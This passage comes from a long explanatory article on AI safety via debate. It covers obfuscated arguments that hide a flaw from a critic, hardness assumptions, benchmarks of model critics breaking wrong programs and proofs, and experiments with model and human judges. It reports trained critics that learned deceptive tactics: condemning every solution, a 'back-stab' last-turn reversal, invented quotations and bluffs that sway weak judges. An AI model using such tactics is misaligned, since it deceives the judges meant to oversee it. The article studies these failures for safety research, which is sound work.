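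The critic has a shortcut if it can find out whether A is true, because it then knows which half of the argument contains the flaw. Twenty such answers are enough to locate the flaw. The construction therefore works only if the claimant can keep finding questions that the critic can't settle but that sound like ones an honest debater would raise. Whether a claimant can do this for ordinary subjects is an empirical question.

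### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Honest arguments can be long and contain many points where a single mistake would be fatal, so making the judge suspicious of all such arguments would count against honest debaters too. Barnes and Christiano drew up trees of honest arguments for their physics problems, and two of the trees had about 30 points each with less than half of the tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the points at the bottom, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

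An honest debater may also have to argue in a way that doesn't match how it reached its belief. An expert often reaches an answer through a shortcut learned from experience. A layperson can't assess the shortcut, so the expert has to justify it at length or do without it.

Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears the claimant say that a flaw is very unlikely and the critic say that there is one but not where it is. A dishonest critic can make this complaint about a sound argument as easily as an honest critic can make it about a flawed one. A judge who believed every such critic would reject sound arguments, and one who ignored them all would accept fabrications.

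Spot checks help less than one might hope. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the 64-step report is sound and that it contains exactly one flaw. If the judge checks k steps at random, it finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability k/64. Bayes' rule then gives the suspicion that should remain if every checked step turns out to be sound:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding a flaw that is there | Remaining chance of a flaw if all checked steps are sound |
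|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 32 | 50% | 33% |
| 57 | 89% | 10% |
| 64 | 100% | 0% |

To lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to 10%, the judge has to check 57 of the 64 steps, so the debate saves it almost no work. Random checks work much better when the conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong, as in Li and colleagues' example of a claim about most papers in a field.

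The critic could instead try to persuade the judge that the argument was built to hide its flaw. One commenter on the Barnes and Christiano post proposed debating this, and Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step. But Barnes worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion can be hard to put into words. Barnes told Filan that an argument in mechanics might look fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges would be in that position for most subjects.

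The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could become good at making them with practice, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes felt pessimistic but didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. A failure by human debaters to produce good obfuscated arguments wouldn't be very reassuring, though, because AI systems might be much better at it than people are.

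### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can establish much less than the original theorem suggested. They wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may use random choices.

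For problems in PSPACE, the full argument can be exponentially long, because the debaters visit only one branch of it. This is safe as long as the critic reliably chooses the branch with the flaw. A limited critic may be unable to, and then the flaw is certain to be found only if someone has the resources to go through the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that in that case the debaters might as well write everything down and let a trained checker read it.

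Arguments within this limit can still be far too long for a person to check. The 64-step report is well within it, since a critic can check all 64 steps, and an AI critic might manage a million. But 40 rounds of splitting would hide one flaw among about a trillion assertions. Barnes and Christiano thought debates might still verify arguments too large for unaided humans to understand, if those arguments were small relative to the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small.

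*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes what this would mean for a model that has learned good shortcuts. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million. Debate is meant to reduce this to 2,000, because the claimant lists its 1,000 steps and then explains only the one that the critic picks as suspicious. But if the list contains answers to questions that neither side can settle, the critic doesn't know which step to pick, and the claimant has to explain every step.

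Some knowledge may not fit into a step-by-step argument. Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule in a debate, the model would have to go back over the training data, which it has not retained in any detail.

The 2024 post also explores a defence in which the critic tests whether the claimant can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. In the factoring case, the critic can multiply two primes it chose, give the product to a fresh copy of the claimant, and ask which intervals contain a factor. The critic knows the answer because it made the number. If the copy answers that no interval contains a factor, the critic has caught it making claims it can't support. The post calls these planted questions *trapdoors*.

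Trapdoors work only if the critic can make a question that it knows the answer to and that the claimant can't tell apart from a real one. The critic can't do this for some problems. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards from a chosen output. Suppose the claimant's argument depends on whether a random string can be hashed together with some other string to give a particular output. To plant a question of this kind, the critic would have to find such a pair of strings, which is the same hard problem.

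The post also suggested letting the critic turn a question into its opposite, but this could be unfair to honest claimants. Finding out whether a map has a route of at most a given length between two towns is easy. Finding out whether it has a longer one that never visits the same place twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. An honest claimant could therefore answer the original question but fail on its opposite. A claimant could also respond to a planted question by saying that it doesn't know. Asked about this in the comments, one of the researchers replied that they didn't know how to make this version of the protocol work, but that a different one with better properties was on the way.

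The gap between the two sides may often be smaller than in the factoring example. Another comment on the post points out that many tasks ask for the best of something, such as the best plan. The claimant gives the best answer it has found, and a critic with a larger budget can win by finding a better one. In the factoring example, a moderately larger budget doesn't help the critic. To tell these cases apart, a developer could give each side more resources in turn and see whether the verdict changes.

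### Which hardness assumptions still stand

An obfuscated argument depends on questions that the critic can't settle, so it matters which problems are hard. Theorists can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they usually assume it. In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned one of the most widely used of these assumptions.

The *exponential time hypothesis* concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this is false. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method replaces cn in the exponent with a quantity on the order of n × log log n / √(log n). This quantity eventually becomes smaller than any fixed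 fraction of n, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

A stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore false too. Many results had assumed one or the other, including the result that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network takes time exponential in the number of people. Such results may still be true, but their proofs rely on a false assumption. An argument that a critic's search must take exponential time can therefore no longer cite the hypothesis. The new method doesn't carry over to every problem in NP. For example, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

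None of this speeds up a critic's search today. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

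Whether P equals NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes they differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. If they were equal, and someone found a practical method, a critic could quickly find any short flaw that a judge could check, and the obfuscated arguments above would stop working. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP and VNP are different, a problem theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P and NP since the late 1970s. The result shows that a certain algebraic expression can't be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but it doesn't settle how hard it is to search for a flaw.

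A proof that P and NP differ would show that some cases of a problem are hard, but it would not guarantee that obfuscated arguments exist. Fortnow notes that existing programs could still do fine on the cases people care about. A dishonest claimant needs an easy way to produce hard cases. Factoring appears to provide one, since anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody is known to be able to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

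News in the past few months has raised doubts about that assumption. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, but the work required a lot of computing power and used no new method. RSA-2048 has more than twice as many digits. A polynomial-time factoring method has existed for decades, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

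In late November a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. It grew out of a blog post in which Aaronson said that the leading companies had unpublished results on code-breaking. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that he then rejected the claim that they had a practical factoring method. A set of Google papers may have added to the confusion. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) explains that they prove how long an existing factoring method takes and don't make it faster.

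In December, however, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that there are unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. If these bear on factoring, the assumption that factoring is hard is weaker than published research suggests.

A fast factoring method would make the RSA-2048 example fail, because the critic could produce the factors. The construction from A, B and C would still work as long as a claimant could find other questions that neither side can settle. In the physics debates, those questions were about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Nobody has proved anything about how hard they are.

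## How well AI critics find flaws and convince judges

Programming contests are a good place to measure how hard flaws are to find, because a computer can check whether the critic is right. A contest solution must give the correct output for every permitted input, so a critic can refute it by supplying one permitted input on which it fails. Anyone can then run the program on that input and compare its output with a correct program's. Demonstrating and judging a flaw take almost no effort, so a critic's success rate mostly reflects how well it searches for such inputs.

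### Breaking wrong programs

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a test built from 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then must write code that prints an input on which the program fails. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs when asked directly, though the researchers estimate that it could have solved 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 5.8% and could have solved an estimated 44.0%. Showing o3-mini a correct program raised its score only to 9.3%, so its low score wasn't due to not knowing the right answer.

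These numbers make refuting look about six times as hard as solving, but the comparison is uneven. Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose programs that were hard to break, favouring ones that had passed many of the contest's tests and discarding 58 that failed on randomly generated inputs. They also inferred the solving rates from the models' contest ratings instead of having the models solve the problems. And a fabricator doesn't need to solve the problem, only to write a wrong program that looks right, which is probably easier than writing a correct one.

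*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site whose users can attack one another's accepted programs. The harder part of its test has 1,046 programs that passed all the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Every model had a higher success rate at breaking these programs than at solving problems. This comparison probably makes refutation look too easy, because the problems to solve include the site's own contest problems, which are known for their difficulty, and a nearly correct program gives the critic much of the solution.

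Newer models are much better at breaking incorrect programs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 1,046 programs without telling them that all were wrong. GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% on the first attempt, about twice what Xu and colleagues had measured for GPT-5. Both groups also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and their figures for it differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so the measurements seem comparable.

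| Test | Model | Problems solved | Wrong programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE | DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% (estimated) | 5.8% |
| REFUTE | o3-mini | 48.7% (estimated) | 8.6% |
| Universal Online Judge, hard | GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| Universal Online Judge, hard | GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Universal Online Judge, hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| Universal Online Judge, hard | Claude Opus 4.8 | No figure | 67.1% |
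| Universal Online Judge, hard | GPT-5.5 | No figure | 77.0% |

Scores also depend heavily on which programs a test includes, so no single percentage measures how hard it is to refute a wrong program. On the hard set above, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than DeepSeek V3.2, which broke 25.4% of the programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports the reverse order on its own collection, with 64.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 35.7% for a Gemini 3 model.

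Deng and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 offered an input meant to make the program fail for only 75.3% of the hard programs, but about 90% of its valid inputs worked. Three quarters of its misses were therefore programs it never tried to break, usually because it judged them correct. Such a critic would gain more from challenging more programs than from getting better at building counterexamples.

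But suspicious critics also reject correct programs. Deng and colleagues built a second test from 900 programs, a third of them correct. In the harder part of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about 32% of the correct programs and GPT-5.5 about 20%. A correct program has no failing input, so a judge who demands one and runs the program on it can't be misled by these false alarms.

Even here, a critic's diagnosis of a fault and its demonstration of that fault don't always succeed together. Three competitive programmers audited 400 diagnoses by Arbiter, a critic that Deng and colleagues had trained. Arbiter's inputs worked for 71.6% of the diagnoses they judged correct, which suggests that it sometimes identified a bug without managing to trigger it. The inputs also worked for 10.3% of the wrong or empty diagnoses, where the program was faulty but not for the reason Arbiter gave.

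Critics can also make repeated attempts to find a flaw. Given up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of a sample of 100 hard programs. Xu and colleagues then ran GPT-OSS-120B on 5,060 programs with full scores and no known faults, and it broke more than 10% of them. They had chosen these programs from problems with many past successful attacks, so the share among all accepted programs is presumably lower. Telling the model what had gone wrong with its last attempt helped no more than having it try again.

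### Finding the wrong step in a proof

A critic has to refute a written proof by pointing to the step that fails, because the proof can't be run. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent mathematical olympiad problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The researchers then gave the solutions to 29 models and scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right cases and its accuracy on wrong ones.

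GPT-5 scored 89.7% at deciding whether a whole solution was right but 70.6% at naming the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7% and 52.5%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the average solution has nine steps and a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than the right step. The whole-solution score also gave a model credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if it had marked the wrong step. In a debate, such a critic would be right that the proof fails but would point the judge to a sound step. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

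Checking competition proofs may not need an expensive model. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, 2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, though up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, the small Qwen3.5-35B did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Research mathematics is harder for critics. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), false proofs that presented incorrect facts from an unfamiliar field in a rigorous-looking form easily deceived models. Reading every step carefully doesn't expose these plausible fabrications, because the critic also has to know, or find out, that the cited fact is false.

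### When the judge is a weaker model

In all of these tests, a computer or an expert decided whether the critic was right. In a debate, the critic instead has to convince a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as both claimant and critic and a weaker one as judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic had no secret evidence.

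Judges' scores are macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 14.0 and 15.7 points on the two puzzle pairs, and by 14.0 points on one programming pair. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the programming gain shrank to 7.3 points. The other two pairs showed no significant change. Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often.

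Debate helped only in the critic-judge pairs where the critic could classify answers better than the judge could on its own. In those pairs, the judge's score with debate ended up within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge.

Those two judges also checked less when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the answer itself. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 67–82% of them in the consultancy conditions and 16–31% in the debate conditions, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Successful judges worked through the answer in at least 91% of the debate verdicts reviewed.

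Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Debate helped the most capable pairs. The two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, were missing in the same pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues offer the result as a hypothesis.

They found more consistently that the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. When they removed the later rebuttals from the three successful pairs, 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come just from extra computation. A developer may therefore need to pay for only one critique to label a single answer.

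### Selecting for answers the judge likes

Judging one answer is easier than withstanding a claimant that has learned what the judge rewards. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated that pressure without training any models, using a method called best-of-N. The researchers generated 50 answers to each question and favoured those the judge scored highest. For the critic, they generated 50 critiques of each answer and favoured those that most lowered the claimant's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both claimant and critic, and a smaller open model was the judge. The study mainly measured whether the chosen answer was correct.

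Results on 28 questions differed by subject. On programming problems, picking answers to please the judge made them less accurate when no critic took part. Adding one critique reversed this, and letting the claimant rebut it raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured verdicts on answers that nobody had selected to fool the judge. Rebuttals may matter more when answers are selected that way, although 28 questions are not much evidence.

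Overall, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that extra critiques helped mainly when their scores were averaged, which made the judge's assessment less noisy. Choosing the most damaging critique added little except in the programming debates with a rebuttal.

But on five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because the critic found a numerical counterexample. One question was to find the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The claimant had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single sample. In one critique, the critic tried two arms of length one and calculated six moves, which matched the formula. The judge gave the claimant a 59%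 chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated four moves for the same case, and the judge lowered that chance to zero.

The correct number is five. The first move always reaches the end of one arm. From there, each pair of moves has an even chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The formula is therefore wrong, and the stronger critique chose a real counterexample, but it convinced the judge with an incorrect calculation. That error would not have mattered in REFUTE, where the critic supplies only the input and a computer calculates the correct output. Here the judge had to answer yes or no in a single word, so it had no space to redo the calculation.

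The critic in this experiment also had to look for flaws in front of the judge, because the researchers had turned off Claude's private reasoning to save money. It often announced a flaw, concluded that it wasn't one, and moved on to another. By the time it found a real flaw, the judge had good reason to distrust it. Letting a critic reason privately first can therefore make flaws easier to demonstrate as well as to find.

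### When the judge is a person

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on non-experts. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

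Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate condition. In the consultancy condition it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each of these comparisons rests on far fewer people. The researchers also arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which left plenty of room for correction. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time on a question with two options. Groups of judges did better when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

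Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both had far more prior knowledge than the human judges, so debate could correct fewer errors and overturn more correct answers. This may explain part of the difference between people and models. That difference also makes the paper's title sound more general than its evidence.

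Judges did much better, with 84% accuracy, in a study by Michael and colleagues in which human experts debated questions about short stories. Obfuscation was not a significant problem in that study, though it had caused Barnes and Christiano's physics debates to fail.

Having a text to check claims against probably explains much of this, because it makes false claims easier to refute and to judge. Whatever refutes a false claim about the story must be somewhere in the story, which limits the search. Both experts have to read the story anyway, so preparing a refutation takes about as much reading as preparing the claim. An expert can then demonstrate the refutation by quoting a sentence or two, which the judge can weigh without reading the rest. A liar can quote selectively or give a strained interpretation, but can't keep inventing subclaims that nobody can settle. In Carro's debates, by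 contrast, judges had only the debaters' word for what had happened.

As with the unnamed drug trial, a text is less useful for refuting a false claim that it contains something, because the critic can only challenge the claimant to produce the passage. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments that debate also loses some of its advantage when the judge can read the text. Debate therefore helps in these studies partly by saving the judge from reading, and we can learn little from that about whether it helps a judge who has all the evidence and still can't assess it.

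### Where refuting cost more than producing

The clearest case of refutation taking longer than writing comes from olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a solution, while marking 200 solutions took over 500 hours of human work. That is at least 2.5 hours each, or ten times as long, which happens to match Brandolini's factor. But the 500 hours cover an initial marking and three rounds of review, and the experts had to mark every step, not just find one error. If the four passes took equal time, each took nearly 40 minutes per solution. The comparison is also between human and machine time, and a model critic could look for errors much faster, though less reliably.

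| Task | Evidence on producing and refuting | Was refuting dearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs, human checkers | Up to 15 minutes to write, at least 2.5 hours to mark and review (Pandit and colleagues) | Yes, in time |
| REFUTE programs | Models solved far more than they broke (Sinha and colleagues) | Harder, but the study did not compare costs |
| Universal Online Judge programs | Models broke a larger share than they solved (Xu and colleagues) | Not harder, on unmatched problems |
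| Short stories, human debaters | Both experts read the same text (Michael and colleagues) | Probably not |
| Code and logic answers, model judges | Accuracy of verdicts (Elasky and colleagues) | No cost measured |
| Science and technology claims | Accuracy of verdicts, with equal word limits for both sides (Carro and colleagues) | No cost measured |

Elasky and colleagues tested the same models on solving problems and on checking answers. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems classified answers correctly 76–91% of the time. This suggests that checking is easier than solving, but guessing would also get many yes-or-no verdicts right, so requiring models to name the fault would be a stricter test.

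None of these studies measured the effort of both producing and refuting the same plausible fabrication. The wrong programs in REFUTE and on the Universal Online Judge came from human contestants who were trying to write correct ones, and nobody recorded how long they took. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on the debaters and $3 on the judge. But that paid for 50 answers, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals, so it reflects the experiment's design rather than the cost of refuting one answer. The figures do show that judging costs little when the judge is a small model that answers in one word.

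Deng and colleagues provide the best data on what searching for flaws costs. The output for one check cost 29 cents with GPT-5.5, $1.13 with Claude Opus 4.8, and less than half a cent with Arbiter, which started as a small open model. Training raised Arbiter's success rate from 40.6% to 62.7%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. These prices exclude the cost of reading the program and running code.

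If one program in a hundred is wrong and every check costs the same, breaking each faulty program would cost about $36 with GPT-5.5 and about 72 cents with Arbiter. Running a contest's fixed tests is cheaper still. Xu and colleagues estimate that it would cost under $500 a year for the Universal Online Judge's roughly 100,000 submissions, compared with about $100,000 for a thorough search by a model at $1 per submission. The extra money would go toward finding faults that the fixed tests miss.

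## When the critic invents the flaw

A critic's false alarm does no harm when a computer can run the disputed program, but most claims can't be tested this way. Suppose all 64 steps of the research report are sound, and the critic writes that the study cited at step 41 left out patients over 65, so its figure can't support the conclusion. The critic made this up in one sentence. To answer it, the claimant has to find the study's passage about who took part and explain it to the judge, who now has two confident accounts of a study it hasn't read.

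A *spurious objection* is a criticism that persuades the judge although the criticised step is sound. The honest claimant then has to refute a plausible fabrication. It is still better off than a critic facing a fabricated report, because the objection identifies the disputed step and the claimant doesn't have to search the other 63. The claimant mostly has to show that the step is sound, but it can do so only if the rules let it reply, and in many debate designs the critic speaks last.

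In two training experiments from 2026, critics learned to object in this way. Both experiments used competition mathematics, and the researchers knew the right answers but kept them from the judge.

### A critic that condemned everything

In July 2026 four researchers published the smaller experiment, which used open models. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B played claimant and critic on the harder questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, was the judge. In the longest version of the debate, the claimant proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, the claimant replied and the critic made a final statement. The researchers estimated that a training step of 512 such debates cost about $2.50, or half a cent per debate, so objections were cheap to produce.

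The claimant's accuracy rose during training. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy was between those of a claimant trained without a critic and one trained directly on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. They also tried a stronger judge, another copy of the Qwen model. This judge could already classify nearly every solution correctly at the start, and the training methods gave similar results.

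Both judges' verdicts got worse over the same period. In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

Transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version it also learned what the researchers call a "back-stab", saying in its first turn that the solution appeared correct and then declaring it wrong in its last. The claimant could reply only between those two turns, before the critic had raised any objection.

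It may seem odd that the claimant improved while the judge was rejecting its correct work. But this kind of training generates several solutions to the same problem, eight in this experiment, and reinforces the ones that earn more than the group's average. What matters is whether correct solutions win more often than wrong ones, even if both usually lose. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this:

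| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Gain from being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Swayed by harsh objections | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Believes every objection | 0% | 0% | None |

In the second row, the judge misjudges three quarters of the correct solutions, but the claimant still earns more by being correct. In the third row, every solution earns the same reward, so there is no difference to train on. The Qwen run seems to have stayed in conditions like those of the second row.

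The researchers blame two features of the rules. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, and nothing rewards it for being honest. It also has a *last-mover advantage*, because nobody can answer its final statement. Possible fixes include having both sides write their final statements at the same time and penalising the critic when the claimant shows that an objection is spurious. The researchers don't yet know whether these changes would make the game robust or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

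Carro and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges can favour the second speaker. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, or giving too much weight to what they learn first. With human judges, anchoring might partly offset the critic's advantage from speaking last.

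The Qwen results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked more on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. They also capped each turn's private reasoning at 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues think the cap was necessary only because the problems were too easy for the model, and that it artificially weakened the debaters. With so little room for reasoning, bluffing may well be easier for a critic than searching for a real error.

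### Limiting the critic to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. Their Gemini claimant and critic could reason privately at length, while the judge, a smaller Gemini model, could solve only about two thirds of the problems on its own. Debate raised peak accuracy modestly, closing about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Accuracy then held steady instead of falling, which is more useful because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

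These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's attacks grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers also report that the claimant's accuracy collapsed, which is worse than the result in the Qwen experiment, where accuracy kept rising. When the critic wins almost every time, the claimant gains little by being correct, and the few debates it does win may reward something other than correctness.

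They attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic tailors its attack to the finished solution, while the claimant has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Giving both an equal chance to speak would not remove this difference.

Kenton and colleagues therefore capped the critic's visible text at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They did not cap the claimant's solution. All three limits led to similar peak accuracy, so the exact limit seems to matter little within this range. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate, though the claimant's accuracy remained stable.

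With the limits in place, the critic settled on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the claimant had really skipped or left unjustified, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference, because training rewarded rejections. The standard prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did confirm them, but by the end it rarely did. Critics prompted instead to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

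A critic can explain a serious error in a hundred words. In one debate, the claimant had to find the minimum of an expression and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained that the claimant's answer required a certain sum to equal its lower bound, about 3.62, where an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. This was correct, and the judge agreed after a long calculation of its own.

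But a critic can also invent a flaw in a hundred words. In another problem, the claimant had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The claimant correctly answered 64 and 1/4. In about 80 words, the critic said the claimant's treatment of a first term of zero was contradictory and called this an "outcome-changing error". The claimant had checked that case separately and rightly ruled it out. The judge sided with the claimant, but only after writing more than a thousand words and going over the same algebra several times. The judge would have needed to do some of that checking anyway, but the critic still wrote far less to make the false objection than the judge did to dismiss it.

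Word limits stop a critic from winning by volume, but they also stop it from explaining a real but subtle flaw in enough detail for a weaker judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer a less restrictive solution. A very tight limit might favour a critic that invents flaws, since asserting that step 41 is wrong takes fewer words than proving it. The experiment did not test this directly, but the similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that the effect was small for these problems.

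Leaving the critic untrained would keep it from learning to mislead, but may also remove the benefit of having one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the claimant did no better than having no critic at all. Allowing draws was no improvement either. In Arcadia Alignment's simulation, an ordinary critic did about as well as a selected one, but a critic that never changes may become inadequate as the claimant learns in training to get past it.

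### Invented quotations and the right of reply

The usual judge in these experiments could catch many bluffs by redoing the mathematics. To test a judge that couldn't, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on what they call "audacious bluffs". It routinely made up quotations from the claimant's solution or falsely accused the claimant of misreading the question, using bold text and capitals for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were usually about copying mistakes.

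An invented quotation should be one of the easiest fabrications to refute, since a simple program could search the solution for the quoted words. But nobody in these debates had any tools, and the judge had too little space to compare the texts carefully. An automatic check like this could make some spurious objections almost useless to the critic, but it wouldn't catch a false claim that the claimant had misunderstood the problem.

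The weakened judge's verdicts were most accurate when the claimant could answer the critic, less accurate when the critic spoke last, and least accurate when there was no critic. The claimant's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without one.

In one of these debates, the claimant correctly solved a pair of equations in x and y. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at the derivative of (ln t)/t, but didn't say that anything was wrong with it. The derivative was right, and the answer didn't depend on it. The claimant replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge dismissed the objection in a few sentences. Without that reply, a weak judge might have taken the vague warning as a sign that something was wrong.

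Being able to reply also gave the claimant a chance to mislead. Its rebuttals used the same bold text and capitals as the critic's attacks, and made accusations against the critic. The judge still returned to the mathematical details, which Kenton and colleagues take as tentative evidence for longer debates. Part of the benefit may come from the claimant having the last word, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of what the claimant wrote.

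Because each training example improves one randomly chosen turn, adding a rebuttal also means that only a third of examples, rather than half, teach the model to write solutions. The developer keeps only the solutions after training, so the other two thirds serve to make the verdict more accurate. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage from adding a rebuttal, so adding one makes sense only when the judge is too weak to assess objections on its own.

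### Knowing the answer and conveying it

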